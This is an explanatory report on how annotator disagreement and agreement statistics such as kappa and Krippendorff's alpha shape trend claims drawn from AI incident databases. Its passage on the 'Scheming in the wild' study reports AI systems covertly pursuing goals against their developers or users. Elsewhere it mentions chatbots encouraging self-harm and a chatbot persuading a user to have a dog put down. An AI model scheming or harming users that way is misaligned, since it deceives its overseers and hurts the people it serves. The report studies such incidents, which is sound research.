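# How far annotator disagreement undermines trends in AI harm data

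## Which claims about AI harm depend on someone's classification?

AI harm data are records of cases in which an artificial intelligence system hurt someone, damaged something or produced harmful content. Public databases collect these cases from news stories about events such as crashes, scams and wrongful arrests. AI companies and researchers also collect them by sampling what models write and rating each sample. Governments, journalists and safety researchers use the records to make trend claims, which are statements that a count, share, average severity or rate of harm has changed over time. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) reported for TIME magazine that AI incidents rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, that reports of malicious actors using AI rose eightfold from 2022, and that reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025.

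Someone had to decide that each of those cases was an AI incident, and then classify it, for example as discrimination or a scam. The category or score they assign is a label, and the person or language model that assigns it is an annotator. Annotators often disagree, and how much this matters for a trend claim depends first on which labels the claim uses. This is easiest to see by following one event until it is counted in a statistic.

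### From a football match to a statistic

On 24 October 2020, the Scottish football club Inverness Caledonian Thistle streamed a match using a camera that uses AI to follow the ball. The camera repeatedly followed an official's bald head instead. SB Nation and The Next Web ran the story as comedy, and both articles ended up in the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive that the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains. The entry is Incident 80, *AI mistakes referee’s bald head for football*.

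Anyone can submit an article to the AIID, and human editors check submissions against the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). They check whether there was a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether the system helped to cause the event, whether the event did harm or very nearly did, and whether the evidence is good enough. The bald-head incident easily meets every criterion except harm. The guide tells editors to leave out ordinary inconvenience, and a reasonable editor could put a spoiled livestream in that category. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, used the same match to show how opinions split. Some people would see a disappointment, while others would argue that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress. The AIID entry names the livestream viewers as the harmed party.

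Near misses cause a similar problem. Under the guide, an event is a near harm and belongs in the database if a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts itself down.

Next the editor decides how many incidents there are. Two articles about one match make one incident, and a later lawsuit or apology would only add a report to the same entry. Other cases are much harder to count. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The AIID records the scandal as one incident, though one could argue for an incident per family. For a coordinated campaign, such as a disinformation operation, the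 current guide allows an entry for the whole campaign and another for a single well-documented episode within it.

The number of entries can therefore differ greatly from the number of harms. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search the AIID for 2025 cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. The model found 12 entries and estimated that they covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Two of the entries accounted for nearly all of those instances.

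Incident 80 has more than one set of harm labels. One set comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, two CSET annotators classify each incident independently before a peer review. The CSET harm taxonomy separates tangible harm, which an outsider can observe and verify (a broken arm, a lost salary), from intangible harm, such as psychological distress or a violation of rights. It also has a field for a few intangible harms of special interest, including discrimination and hateful or misleading content. For the football match, that field is marked "no". CSET's labels covered 214 incidents when Paeth and colleagues wrote, well under a third of the database.

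Another set of labels on the same entry is tagged "Machine-Classified". In this set, the match is under "lack of capability or robustness", a category from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts AI risks into seven broad domains. That category describes what went wrong with the camera but not who, if anyone, was harmed. Charts of incidents "by type" often use such categories, so readers may want to check whether the types are types of harm or types of failure.

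The machine labels come from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which applies a language model to the whole AIID. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker covers about 1,600 incidents, and a company called Arcola AI runs the software. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original version, which sent each incident to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet twice. The model first summarised the news reports, made a structured list of the harms and assigned the risk categories. It then scored severity from that list alone, because commentary in the original articles had contributed to misclassifications.

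The severity scale runs from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"), and the model applies it separately to each category of harm, such as physical injury, financial loss and privacy. There were originally ten categories and there are now 13. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* specifies that "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so an incident that caused a trivial physical injury can get the same label for physical harm as one that caused none. In some categories, almost every incident scores 1. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* page notes that only one incident has ever scored above 1 for direct environmental damage.

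CSET's first taxonomy used "negligible" differently. Each incident got a single overall severity, and "negligible" meant a minor inconvenience or expense that was easy to fix. Of roughly 100 incidents, 46 got that label.

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes an export of the Tracker's data with three severity scores, for direct, indirect and inferred harm, in each of ten harm categories. Anyone who wants to say that incidents are getting more severe has to choose which of the 30 scores per incident to use and how to combine them.

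Last, counting incidents by year requires a date for each one. The match has an obvious date, but a discriminatory hiring tool may have run unnoticed for years. Under the guide, editors use the date of the first known harm, then the date of a lawsuit or investigation if that is missing, then the date of the first public report. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, pooled three incident databases and compared the date when harm began with the date under which the database listed the incident. Among incidents with both dates, the listed date was a median of 117 days later, and for a quarter of them it was at least 485 days later. Gaps this long can easily move an incident into another year's total.

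### The same judgements made by software

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a much larger collection called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). It defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly have led to harm but did not. At AIM, language models make nearly all of the decisions that editors make at the AIID.

According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles into events and passes on those that mention AI. A small model (GPT-4o mini) removes events that appear irrelevant, and a larger one (GPT-4o) sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and if most of an event's articles get a different label, the event takes that label. For example, if two of an incident's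 three articles are classified as hazards, the event becomes a hazard. A third model, o3-mini, writes the summary, assigns harm type and severity, and checks whether the event belongs with any of the ten most similar ones already in the collection.

In that last step, the system collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to be recorded as separate events. Lawsuits and trend pieces often appear months after the event.

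Partly for such reasons, the databases differ greatly in size. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID and 9,218 in the AIM, plus 5,312 hazards. Allmendinger and colleagues later rescreened the AIM's records for actual harm and merged duplicates, including events already in other databases, which left 6,129 AIM incidents. Each of these figures depends on rules about what to include and what to merge, so none is the true number of AI incidents.

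### Ratings of what models write

The other source of harm labels is annotators, who read a model's reply or a whole conversation and mark it as toxic, biased, unsafe or acceptable. They can catch harms that no journalist would hear about, and because they can label a sample of known size, researchers can calculate a rate directly.

One example is OpenAI's data on suicide and self-harm, which Mengesha and colleagues used for a case study. In October 2025 the company reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also published how often different models gave "desired" and "undesired" replies in difficult conversations of this kind. From these results, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's default model gave undesired replies about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September,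 and 8% for the rest of the year. These figures depend on classifying which conversations show signs of suicidal intent and which replies are undesired.

### Five kinds of trend claim

Trend claims about AI harm come in five main kinds, and they do not all need the same labels.

| Kind of claim | Calculation | Judgements it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Total count | Incidents per year | What is an incident, which reports to merge, which date to use |
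| Share by harm type | Incidents of one type ÷ all incidents | The same, plus the type of each incident |
| Share above a severity cut-off | Incidents at or above a chosen score ÷ all incidents | The same as for a total count, plus which side of the cut-off each incident falls on |
| Average severity | Sum of scores ÷ number of incidents | The same as for a total count, plus every score, and what to do with incidents that have no harm of that type |
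| Harm per use | Harmful cases ÷ uses | Which cases are harmful, and which uses belong in the comparison |

A total count can vary widely just from how reports are merged, even though it doesn't require anyone to agree on harm types or severity. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIM for US cases of chatbots and self-harm and found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, nearly a tenfold rise. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

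Incident counts also change for reasons unrelated to labelling. Journalists cover only some harms, and contributors submit only some of that coverage. Atherton, an editor at the AIID, told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. Atherton and McGregor therefore warn researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure. These distortions are serious and would remain even if annotators agreed on every label. Labelling error, the subject here, adds to them.

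Claims about each category's share of incidents or coverage are common. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing proportion of incidents every year from 2021 to 2025, while the proportion due to lack of capability or robustness fell. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts coverage into 14 themes and tracks which ones grow or shrink as a share of the total. Where each incident gets only one type, the label chosen for a doubtful case affects two shares. For example, an annotator could classify a deepfake of a politician promoting a fake investment as fraud or as disinformation, and either choice leaves the other category with one fewer incident.

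When a measure uses a cut-off score, disagreement between annotators affects it only if their scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. If the cut-off is 3, a disagreement between 2 and 3 changes the result, but one between 4 and 5 does not. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories* page reports that incidents with moderate and high scores in several harm categories almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. This figure is a count above a cut-off rather than a share, so it also has the problems of total counts.

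Average severity can mislead because "negligible" can mean either slight harm or no harm of that type. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten incidents in each of two years. In the first year, eight involve no privacy harm and score 1, and two score 4, so the average is 1.6. In the second year, five involve no privacy harm and score 1, and five score 3, so the average is 2.0. Average privacy severity has risen, but among the incidents that involved any privacy harm it has dropped from 4 to 3. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* page claims that toxic and malicious content has become more severe over seven years, with fewer "negligible" labels each year. That may be true, but it may also be that more of the incidents now involve such content.

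Harm per use comes closest to showing whether the systems are getting more dangerous, which is what most people want to know. It can fall even when the total count of harms rises. In their self-harm case study, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US conversations with a bad reply rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Over the same period, the conversations in which users sought this kind of support rose from about 4 million to 12 million. Total harm therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7, while the proportion of these conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about a third. Mengesha and colleagues state that this comparison assumes OpenAI's calibration of its measurement, whatever it was, stayed the same. If annotators became more lenient about what counted as an "undesired" reply between one model and the next, that change accounts for some of the measured improvement.

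## How is agreement between annotators measured?

To find out how much labels depend on who assigned them, researchers have two or more annotators label the same items separately and then compare the results. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two annotators chose the same label:

Pₒ = matching items ÷ all items

Percent agreement is easy to understand but hard to compare between studies, because annotators sometimes agree by chance. Two people who pick labels at random will agree on about half the items if there are two labels, and on about a third if there are three. Chance agreement is even higher when one label is very common. Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* gives an example in which 95% of items belong to one category. Annotators who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of the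 items.

### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how far two annotators agree beyond chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For each label, the share of items that one annotator gave that label is multiplied by the other annotator's share, and the results are added up to give Pₑ. Kappa is 1 if the annotators agree on everything, 0 if they do no better than chance, and negative if they do worse. It suits two annotators using labels with no natural order, such as harm types or "biased" and "not biased".

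Suppose annotators A and B decide whether each of 100 incidents involves discrimination. The table gives invented results for two databases, one where discrimination is common and one where it is rare.

| | Discrimination common | Discrimination rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 45 | 5 |
| Only A says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only B says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Both say no | 45 | 85 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
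| Agreement by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

When discrimination is common, each annotator says yes to half of the incidents, so Pₑ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 and kappa is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80. When it is rare, each says yes to 10% of incidents, so Pₑ is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 and kappa is 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44.

The two databases have the same percent agreement, but B confirms 45 of A's 50 discrimination labels in one and only 5 of A's 10 in the other. When both annotators say yes equally often, as here, Artstein and Poesio's algebra reduces kappa to the share of A's "yes" incidents that B also labels "yes" minus the share of A's "no" incidents that B labels "yes". Kappa is therefore 0.80 (90% − 10%) where discrimination is common and 0.44 (50% − 6%) where it is rare.

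### Is a low kappa for rare harms a flaw?

Some statisticians call the combination of high percent agreement and low kappa a paradox, and attribute it to a flaw in kappa. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* sets out their case. Annotators may say no to most incidents because they correctly see that most don't involve discrimination, but kappa's correction for chance doesn't account for that expertise. The correction assumes that annotators always guess, which is unrealistic.

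The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative to kappa called AC1. It has the same form as kappa, but for two labels it calculates chance agreement as Pₑ = 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items to which the annotators said yes. Chance agreement therefore shrinks as a harm becomes rarer. AC1 is 0.80 for the database where discrimination is common and 0.88 for the one where it is rare, which reverses kappa's ranking of the two.

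*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) contrasts Gwet's view with that of Kraemer and colleagues, who argue that high reliability is hard to show with any measure when nearly all the items are alike. Artstein and Poesio also consider the low kappa justified. Reliable annotators can tell categories apart, but someone who answers "no" to every item can agree with a colleague most of the time without finding any cases of discrimination.

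Kappa's defenders have the better argument when the claim is about a trend in a rare harm. The count of discrimination incidents includes only "yes" labels, and A and B share only five of those. Their shared "no" labels on 85 other incidents give little reason to trust the count. Still, a low kappa does not mean that most labels are wrong. In the example where 95% of items belong to one category, labelling at random in those proportions would still get about 90% of the labels right.

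The effect appears in real AI harm data. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to find and summarise Reddit posts about AI harm, and two researchers independently checked samples of its work. On whether posts described AI harm, the researchers agreed for 90% of 100 posts, and kappa was 0.78. On whether the harm in each summary really appeared in the original post, they agreed for 92% of 100 summaries, but kappa was only 0.29. Nearly all the summaries were accurate, so there were few errors to agree on. AC1 for the same check was 0.91.

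The two annotators also checked the model's ratings of how severe each post's author seemed to find the harm. They agreed on seven of eight posts, but kappa was 0. This happens whenever only one annotator gives every item the same verdict, because observed agreement then equals the agreement expected by chance. If one says "correct" eight times and the other says it seven times, both figures are seven eighths.

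Kappa also depends on how researchers choose the sample. In the check that gave 0.78, the model had flagged half of the posts as AI harm. In the full collection of 5.7 million posts, it flagged about one in ten, so kappa there could be quite different. For reasons like these, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percent agreement alongside chance-corrected coefficients. Publishing the full table of labels is better because it lets readers calculate any coefficient they prefer.

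### Agreement on severity scores

Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between severity scores of 2 and 3 as no better than one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses:

weighted κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ ÷ Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ)

Oᵢⱼ is the share of items that annotator A scored i and annotator B scored j, Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, and wᵢⱼ is the penalty for that pair of scores. Quadratic weighted kappa sets the penalty to (i − j)², so a one-point disagreement has a penalty of 1 and a four-point disagreement has a penalty of 16. This measure suits ordered scores from two annotators, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) uses it for harm severity.

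Its tolerance of near misses is a problem when a statistic depends on a severity cut-off. Suppose two annotators, A and B, score ten incidents from 1 to 5. They agree on eight, giving six incidents a 1, one a 4 and one a 5. They disagree on the other two. In one case, A scores both incidents 2 and B scores both 3 (near misses). In the other case, A scores both 1 and B scores both 5 (far misses).

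| | Near misses | Far misses |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Incidents A scores 3 or above | 2 | 2 |
| Incidents B scores 3 or above | 4 | 4 |
| Ordinary kappa for "3 or above" | 0.55 | 0.55 |

B finds twice as many severe incidents as A, just as in the version with far misses, even though the weighted kappa of 0.95 looks excellent. Anyone who reports the share of incidents above a severity cut-off should therefore also calculate ordinary kappa for the yes-or-no decision of whether each incident is above it.

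Weighted kappa can also be very low when annotators nearly always agree. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, one set of ratings had 78.6% exact agreement and no disagreement larger than one point, but its quadratic weighted kappa was −0.11 because almost all the ratings were in one category. AI severity scores could easily have the same problem, since almost every incident scores 1 for some types of harm.

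### More annotators and missing labels

Large labelling projects often have many annotators, each of whom sees only some of the items. Krippendorff's alpha (α) can handle this. It compares disagreements instead of agreements:

α = 1 − (Dₒ ÷ Dₑ)

Dₒ is the average distance between two labels for the same item, and Dₑ is the average distance between two labels drawn at random from the whole pool. For harm types, the distance is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't. For severity scores, researchers can choose a distance that grows with the gap between the scores. Alpha therefore works for almost any kind of label, as long as the distance makes sense.

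The choice of distance can change alpha a lot. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, had five people read 40 newspaper articles and rate a political candidate's chances on a four-point scale, with some ratings missing. Treating the ratings as ordered gave an alpha of 0.76, while treating them as unordered categories gave 0.48, because most disagreeing ratings were only one step apart.

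Alpha also treats annotators as interchangeable, while kappa calculates chance agreement from how often each annotator uses each label. If one annotator says "biased" far more often than another, kappa counts part of that difference as chance. Artstein and Poesio recommend a pooled coefficient such as alpha for the usual situation, in which annotators label a small shared sample and then label the rest alone. Alpha and kappa usually differ only slightly. For the two discrimination tables, alpha is 0.80 and 0.45.

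### What counts as good agreement?

Many studies translate kappa into words using a scale from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*:

| Description | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Almost perfect | Above 0.80 |
| Substantial | Above 0.60, up to 0.80 |
| Moderate | Above 0.40, up to 0.60 |
| Fair | Above 0.20, up to 0.40 |
| Slight | From 0 up to 0.20 |
| Poor | Negative |

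Landis and Koch called these bands "clearly arbitrary". They wanted consistent words for discussing one example, in which two neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis from patient records. Almost 50 years later, MIT presents the same bands as the usual way to interpret weighted kappa for AI incidents.

Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, set stricter thresholds. By his convention, 0.80 or above is good reliability, values from 0.667 to 0.80 support only tentative conclusions, and anything lower is too unreliable to use. Artstein and Poesio note that Krippendorff first proposed the 0.667 threshold very cautiously, and later described even 0.80 as "a pretty low standard".

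A coefficient of 0.65 is "substantial" agreement under Landis and Koch's convention but too low for even a tentative conclusion under Krippendorff's. Neither convention measures how far off a count or a trend might be, which policymakers would need to know.

### How much can a small sample show?

An agreement coefficient is an estimate from a sample, so it needs a confidence interval, a range of values reasonably consistent with the data. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, considers reporting one essential. For the invented discrimination tables, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval for kappa of about 0.68 to 0.92 where discrimination is common and 0.16 to 0.73 where it is rare. The second interval runs from "slight" to "substantial" agreement, even though the annotators labelled 100 incidents, because kappa depends heavily on the 15 incidents that at least one annotator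 labelled "yes".

Even percent agreement is very uncertain when it is measured on only ten incidents. If two annotators agree on eight of ten, their true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. MIT had two reviewers classify ten incidents, and warns that reclassifying one incident would change percent agreement by ten points.

MIT gives a sample size of 100 for severity because the reviewers scored each of the ten incidents for ten types of harm. But these 100 items are not independent. A reviewer who doubts that an AI system caused an accident may give lower scores for physical, financial and psychological harm, so one difference in how the reviewers read a report can produce several disagreements.

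A standard formula from survey statistics treats 100 ratings, with ten ratings per incident, as worth about 100 ÷ (1 + 9ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between results within the same incident. That is about 27 independent ratings if ρ is 0.3, and ten if the results within each incident are perfectly correlated. The true value of ρ for MIT's ratings is unknown.

Researchers can estimate the uncertainty in an agreement coefficient by resampling whole incidents. With ten incidents, they draw ten at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate the coefficient. They do this thousands of times to see how much it varies. Hayes and Krippendorff instead resampled pairs of ratings and got an interval of 0.71 to 0.81 for their 40 articles. That interval is probably too narrow, because pairs of ratings for the same article are related. Resampling whole incidents avoids this error, but ten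 incidents are too few for a trustworthy interval by any method.

Measured agreement also depends on which incidents are chosen. Hayes and Krippendorff recommend a random sample of the data in question. MIT chose one incident from each of seven risk domains and another from each of the three most common domains, so the agreement it measured may differ from agreement across the whole database.

### Agreement is not correctness

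Annotators can agree perfectly and all be wrong. If their instructions are to classify every deepfake as disinformation, they will probably agree on the label for a deepfake used to steal money, but the fraud count will still be too low. Artstein and Poesio compare this to two witnesses who share a prejudice. James points out that disagreement can reflect real ambiguity in the item, not just carelessness.

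Annotators can also agree because they influenced each other. If they discuss a case before choosing a label, their agreement shows little about how they would have labeled it separately, so researchers have to calculate agreement coefficients before anyone settles on a consensus label. Showing annotators the same suggested label may have a similar effect. In Rowe and colleagues' study, researchers judged whether the model's severity ratings were right. Two people might both accept a rating of "moderate" even if, without seeing it, one would have chosen "low" and the other "high".

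To measure whether labels are correct, researchers have to compare them with reference labels that they treat as correct. They can then estimate sensitivity (the share of true cases that annotators catch) and specificity (the share of non-cases that annotators correctly leave out), which kappa alone doesn't provide.

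## How well do annotators agree on AI incidents?

Most tests of how well annotators agree on AI incidents have been small, and their results range from barely better than chance to almost perfect agreement. Annotators agreed least on how severe a harm was and most on the technical cause of a server failure. Part of that gap comes from the subject matter, but the evidence annotators had and the rules they followed seem to matter at least as much.

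### How severe was the harm?

In June 2026, MIT tested how well people agree when labelling incidents for its AI Incident Tracker. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the original reports of ten incidents and filled in a survey, using the same criteria as the language model that normally labels incidents. They had to ignore anything else they knew about the incidents. The weighted kappa across their scores for the ten types of harm was 0.31.

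That is low, but they could still have agreed on most of the scores. A single incident rarely involves more than a few of the ten types of harm, so most scores were probably 1 ("negligible"), which tends to lower kappa. In an invented example, reviewers A and B each score 100 cases, using only 1 and 3. Both give a 1 in 80 cases and a 3 in five. In eight cases only A gives a 3, and in the other seven only B does. They agree on 85 of the 100 scores, yet their weighted kappa is 0.31. They also report almost the same number of harms (13 and 12), but only five harms are on both lists.

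The reviewers also assigned each case a risk tier under the EU AI Act, from minimal to unacceptable. Weighted kappa was 0.56, higher than for severity, but ten incidents are too few to show that legal risk is easier to judge. Treating weighted kappa as an ordinary correlation gives a rough 95% interval of −0.1 to 0.9 for the risk tier. For severity, the interval is about 0.1 to 0.5 even if all 100 scores are treated as independent, which they are not.

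MIT suggests that the reviewers disagreed because they had different experience, the incident reports were incomplete and the categories require judgement. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* page describes the language model's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to the agreement between two experts, but the experts did not agree closely on severity.

An older test found even lower agreement, though it used imagined harms instead of real incidents. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *FARSIGHT*, asked 42 people recruited at Google how AI applications such as an email summariser or a maths tutor might hurt someone. Seven raters with experience in responsible AI then judged the 989 resulting harms, with three raters for each harm. They rated on a four-point scale how far they agreed that the harm was likely and that it would "severely impact" the people concerned. The average weighted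 kappa between pairs of raters was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity.

Annotators of real incidents should agree more than this, because they know what happened. Wang and colleagues' raters could look up the prompt and context of each AI feature, but each harm was only a short description of who might suffer and how. They also rated their agreement with a statement, on a scale that didn't describe what a 2 or a 3 looks like. Participants in the sessions disagreed about what a harm is. One suggested harm was that students without the maths tutor might feel left behind. Some participants thought this was important, while others objected to counting harms to people who never use the product.

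The best agreement on a graded score comes from *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. The study collected posts on X in which users shared screenshots of conversations with AI systems, or links to them, and looked for signs that the systems were scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what their developers or users want. Two expert reviewers gave 52 of the posts a score out of nine, and their weighted kappa was 0.70. The same rough method as before gives an interval of 0.53 to 0.82.

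This score depends heavily on how convincing the evidence is and does not measure severity in MIT's sense. A 5, for instance, requires a transcript or screenshot that looks more like scheming than an ordinary mistake. The project scores harm separately, but the two reviewers tested only the scheming score.

The choice of posts probably raised agreement too. Shaffer Shane and colleagues picked examples of every behaviour they were interested in, along with posts that showed no sign of scheming, and a sample with clear cases at both ends tends to raise kappa. Clear cases of scheming are rare in the project's real data. Of the 183,420 posts that passed an initial screening, only 895 (about one in 200) scored 5 or more.

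A score of 5 is also the project's cut-off for counting a post as an incident. After merging duplicates, Shaffer Shane and colleagues had 698 incidents, and 516 of them scored exactly 5. Weighted kappa treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 as minor, but a score one point lower would have removed nearly three-quarters of these incidents from the count. The consensus labels also hide some disagreement over what counts as an incident. If two reviewers' scores were no more than two points apart, the consensus label was their average. A post that one reviewer scored 4 and the other scored 6 therefore got a 5 and counted as an incident, although the first reviewer's score would have excluded it.

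### What kind of harm was it, and what caused it?

The best evidence on harm types comes from *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, 86% of them from the OECD's monitor. The team gave each incident one category for the harm to the individual child, another for the wider harm to society, and one "failure mode", meaning the main thing that went wrong. Two team members labelled independently, then settled their disagreements by discussion. To measure reliability, the team compared the two members' pre-discussion labels on 150 randomly chosen incidents.

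Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure modes. If the 150 incidents had about the same mix of categories as the full dataset, the annotators chose different harm categories for roughly one incident in five and different failure modes for a little over one in four. Krippendorff would allow only tentative conclusions from alpha values in this range, and Jiao and colleagues call their findings about failure modes provisional.

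The annotators had particular trouble separating "contextual norms violation" from "governance noncompliance". An example of a norms violation is Snapchat's chatbot discussing age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. An example of noncompliance is Amazon keeping recordings of children's voices after parents had asked it to delete them. An incident can easily be both, since a product that is unsuitable for children often also breaks a rule about children.

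These two categories contain 625 of the 1,331 incidents, or 47%. Claiming that one is growing faster than the other relies on the distinction that annotators found hardest to make. A claim about the two combined would be much safer. Annotators also struggled to tell improper use from malicious use, a distinction that depends on the user's intent.

Annotators also disagreed most about harm in a very small test on security incidents, which are attacks on AI systems. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, first posted in 2024 and revised in 2026) describes how three of its authors tagged five incidents. Because they could write their own tags, agreement was measured with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tags that annotators share by the number of different tags they used. The average was 0.71, which isn't comparable to a kappa of 0.71 because the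 index doesn't correct for chance. Two of the annotators had much less background in harm than the third, and five incidents are too few to show whether the topic or their inexperience caused the disagreement. The annotators also disagreed about whether an attack would work on other AI systems, a question for which no standard method exists.

Agreement can be much better when the question is purely technical. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers 156 serious failures in a Microsoft service that runs language models for customers. Engineers assigned each failure to one of four root causes: infrastructure, model configuration, operations, or the inference engine (the software that runs the model). The team then labelled 31 of the failures again, and kappa between the old and new labels was 0.89 (95% interval 0.75 to 1.00). The paper gives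 raw agreement as about 90%, which must be rounded down, because 90% agreement on four categories would give a kappa of at most 0.87. A kappa of 0.89 fits 29 matching labels out of 31, or 94%.

Jiao and colleagues' annotators agreed no better on causes than on harms, which counts against the view that causes are objective and harms are subjective. Sampling error is also unlikely to explain the whole gap between the agreement scores of 0.67 for their failure modes and 0.89 for Microsoft's root causes.

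A more likely explanation is that the engineers had an easier job. They could consult runtime logs, dashboards and detailed post-mortem reports, while Jiao and colleagues relied on public sources such as news stories and court filings. The engineers had only four categories, and they had already revised their rulebook after two people tested a draft on about a fifth of the incidents. When a failure had several causes, their rule was to choose the one mentioned first in the incident summary. A rule like this makes annotators agree whether or not the first cause mentioned is the most important.

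Some large studies publish only the annotators' final labels. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues classified 499 incidents. Two of the authors trained together on a tenth of the incidents, worked through the rest independently, and met periodically to resolve every disagreement. Their description of the method includes no agreement coefficient, so readers can't tell how many labels the discussions changed.

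### Why are some incidents so hard to classify?

Many incidents fit more than one category. In 2023, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nudes. Jiao and colleagues classify the harm to the girls as one of representation and dignity, because it lies in how the images depict them to others, but "psychological" would also be reasonable. In 2025, an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues classify this as a loss of autonomy rather than physical harm, because no one was injured. Decisions like these help annotators stay consistent, but another team could just as reasonably decide the other way.

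Causes overlap in the same way. When a lawyer cites court cases that a chatbot invented, both the chatbot and the lawyer who didn't check have failed. Li and colleagues recorded both causes for incidents like this. Jiao and colleagues allowed only one main cause per incident, so their annotators would have to count it as either a technical failure or misuse. MIT has the same problem with its risk categories, and suggests that a future version could score how relevant each category is instead of picking one.

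The reports often leave out the fact that would settle the question. Paeth and colleagues, drawing on their experience with the AI Incident Database, explain that editors rely on public sources and frequently can't find out how the system worked or how many people it hurt. Some of this information doesn't exist, for example because a company's logs were incomplete or destroyed. The available reporting was not enough for Jiao and colleagues to assign a category of individual harm to 112 of their 1,331 incidents.

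Annotators therefore need a rule for doubtful cases, and teams have chosen very different ones. Li and colleagues assumed the worst. In one of their incidents, a chatbot persuaded a user to have their dog put down. Nobody knew whether this was the wrong decision for the dog, but the annotators coded the incident as if it was wrong and had caused the owner significant harm. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, was much stricter about discrimination. Its annotators could answer "yes" only if there was clear evidence of it, and had to mark the incident as unsure if accounts conflicted, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page.

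Two annotators who follow the same rule may agree very well, whatever the rule is. But a team that assumes the worst will record more harm than a team that waits for clear evidence, even if both read the same articles. An agreement coefficient calculated within one team doesn't measure this difference. According to the AI Incident Database, organisations that use other definitions may disagree with CSET about whether an incident is an AI harm at all.

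Annotators can also find it hard to decide when a rule for doubtful cases applies. Jiao and colleagues' annotators added a "worst-case" flag when they could not confirm from reports whether a harm had fully happened. This was a yes-or-no decision, but kappa was only 0.58, the lowest of the study's three results.

Other facts would be unavailable even to a perfect investigator. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. This question is about something that did not happen, and Paeth and colleagues point out that the answer may be unattainable. Similarly, for intangible harms, it is often impossible to know whether someone was actually distressed or misled, or merely could have been.

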